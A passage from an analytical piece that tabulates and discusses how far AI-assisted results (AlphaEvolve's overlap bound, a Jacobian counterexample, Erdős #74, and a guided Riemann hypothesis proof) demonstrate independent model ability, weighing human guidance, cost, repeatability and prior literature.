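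The table applies these tests to AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.380924 on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the Jacobian counterexample, the disproof of #74 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also records human guidance, because a system may do well on several tests even when a person supplied the main idea.

| Test | Minimum overlap bound | Jacobian map | Erdős #74 | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
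| Attempts and cost | unknown | unknown | 6 attempts; $47 to $271 each | unknown |
| Human guidance | people chose the formulation | a person suggested the question; the rest is unknown | none during the attempts | substantial, over months |
| Blind search at equal budget | unknown; repeated sampling from another model did better | hopeless among general maps; perhaps feasible in a small family | not tried; four other models failed with $300 | not feasible |
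| Verifier removed | impossible, as the search needs scores | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Success on repeat | unknown for AlphaEvolve; other systems beat the bound | succeeded from detailed hints; otherwise unknown | 6 of 6, with three arguments | unknown |
| Problems without a cheap check | AlphaEvolve needs a score | unknown | 7 of 10 in First Proof, by the released model | unknown for the same model |
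| Prior literature | tiny gain with a known kind of construction | possible sources; their influence is unknown | no earlier solution known | adapts a known method; no earlier proof |
| Explains or generalises | no | people later explained and extended it | covers every network that meets the condition | extends to related functions; experts are still studying it |

The minimum overlap bound looks most like the product of a search. People chose the formulation, the gain was three millionths, and plain repeated sampling later did better, although we don't know whether the budgets were comparable. This doesn't make the bound less correct or useful, but it does mean we can learn little from it about what AlphaEvolve's language model could do on a problem without a score.

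Erdős #74 provides the clearest evidence of ability, mainly because Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problem and set the rules before they knew the outcome. The model worked alone, succeeded every time and found several arguments. That rules out a lucky guess and makes recall unlikely, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other hard problems. The model's official attempts at the other 67 conjectures in the benchmark produced only one more success.

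The Riemann proof is a far greater mathematical achievement than the disproof of #74, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge guided the work. Another successful run with Alpöge's guidance wouldn't show how much Claude contributed. A fairer test would give only the statement to a version of the model trained before the proof appeared.

For the Jacobian map, most of the unknown entries concern the original session with Fable. If Anthropic kept the logs, it could fill in the number of attempts, the cost and the human guidance without new experiments.
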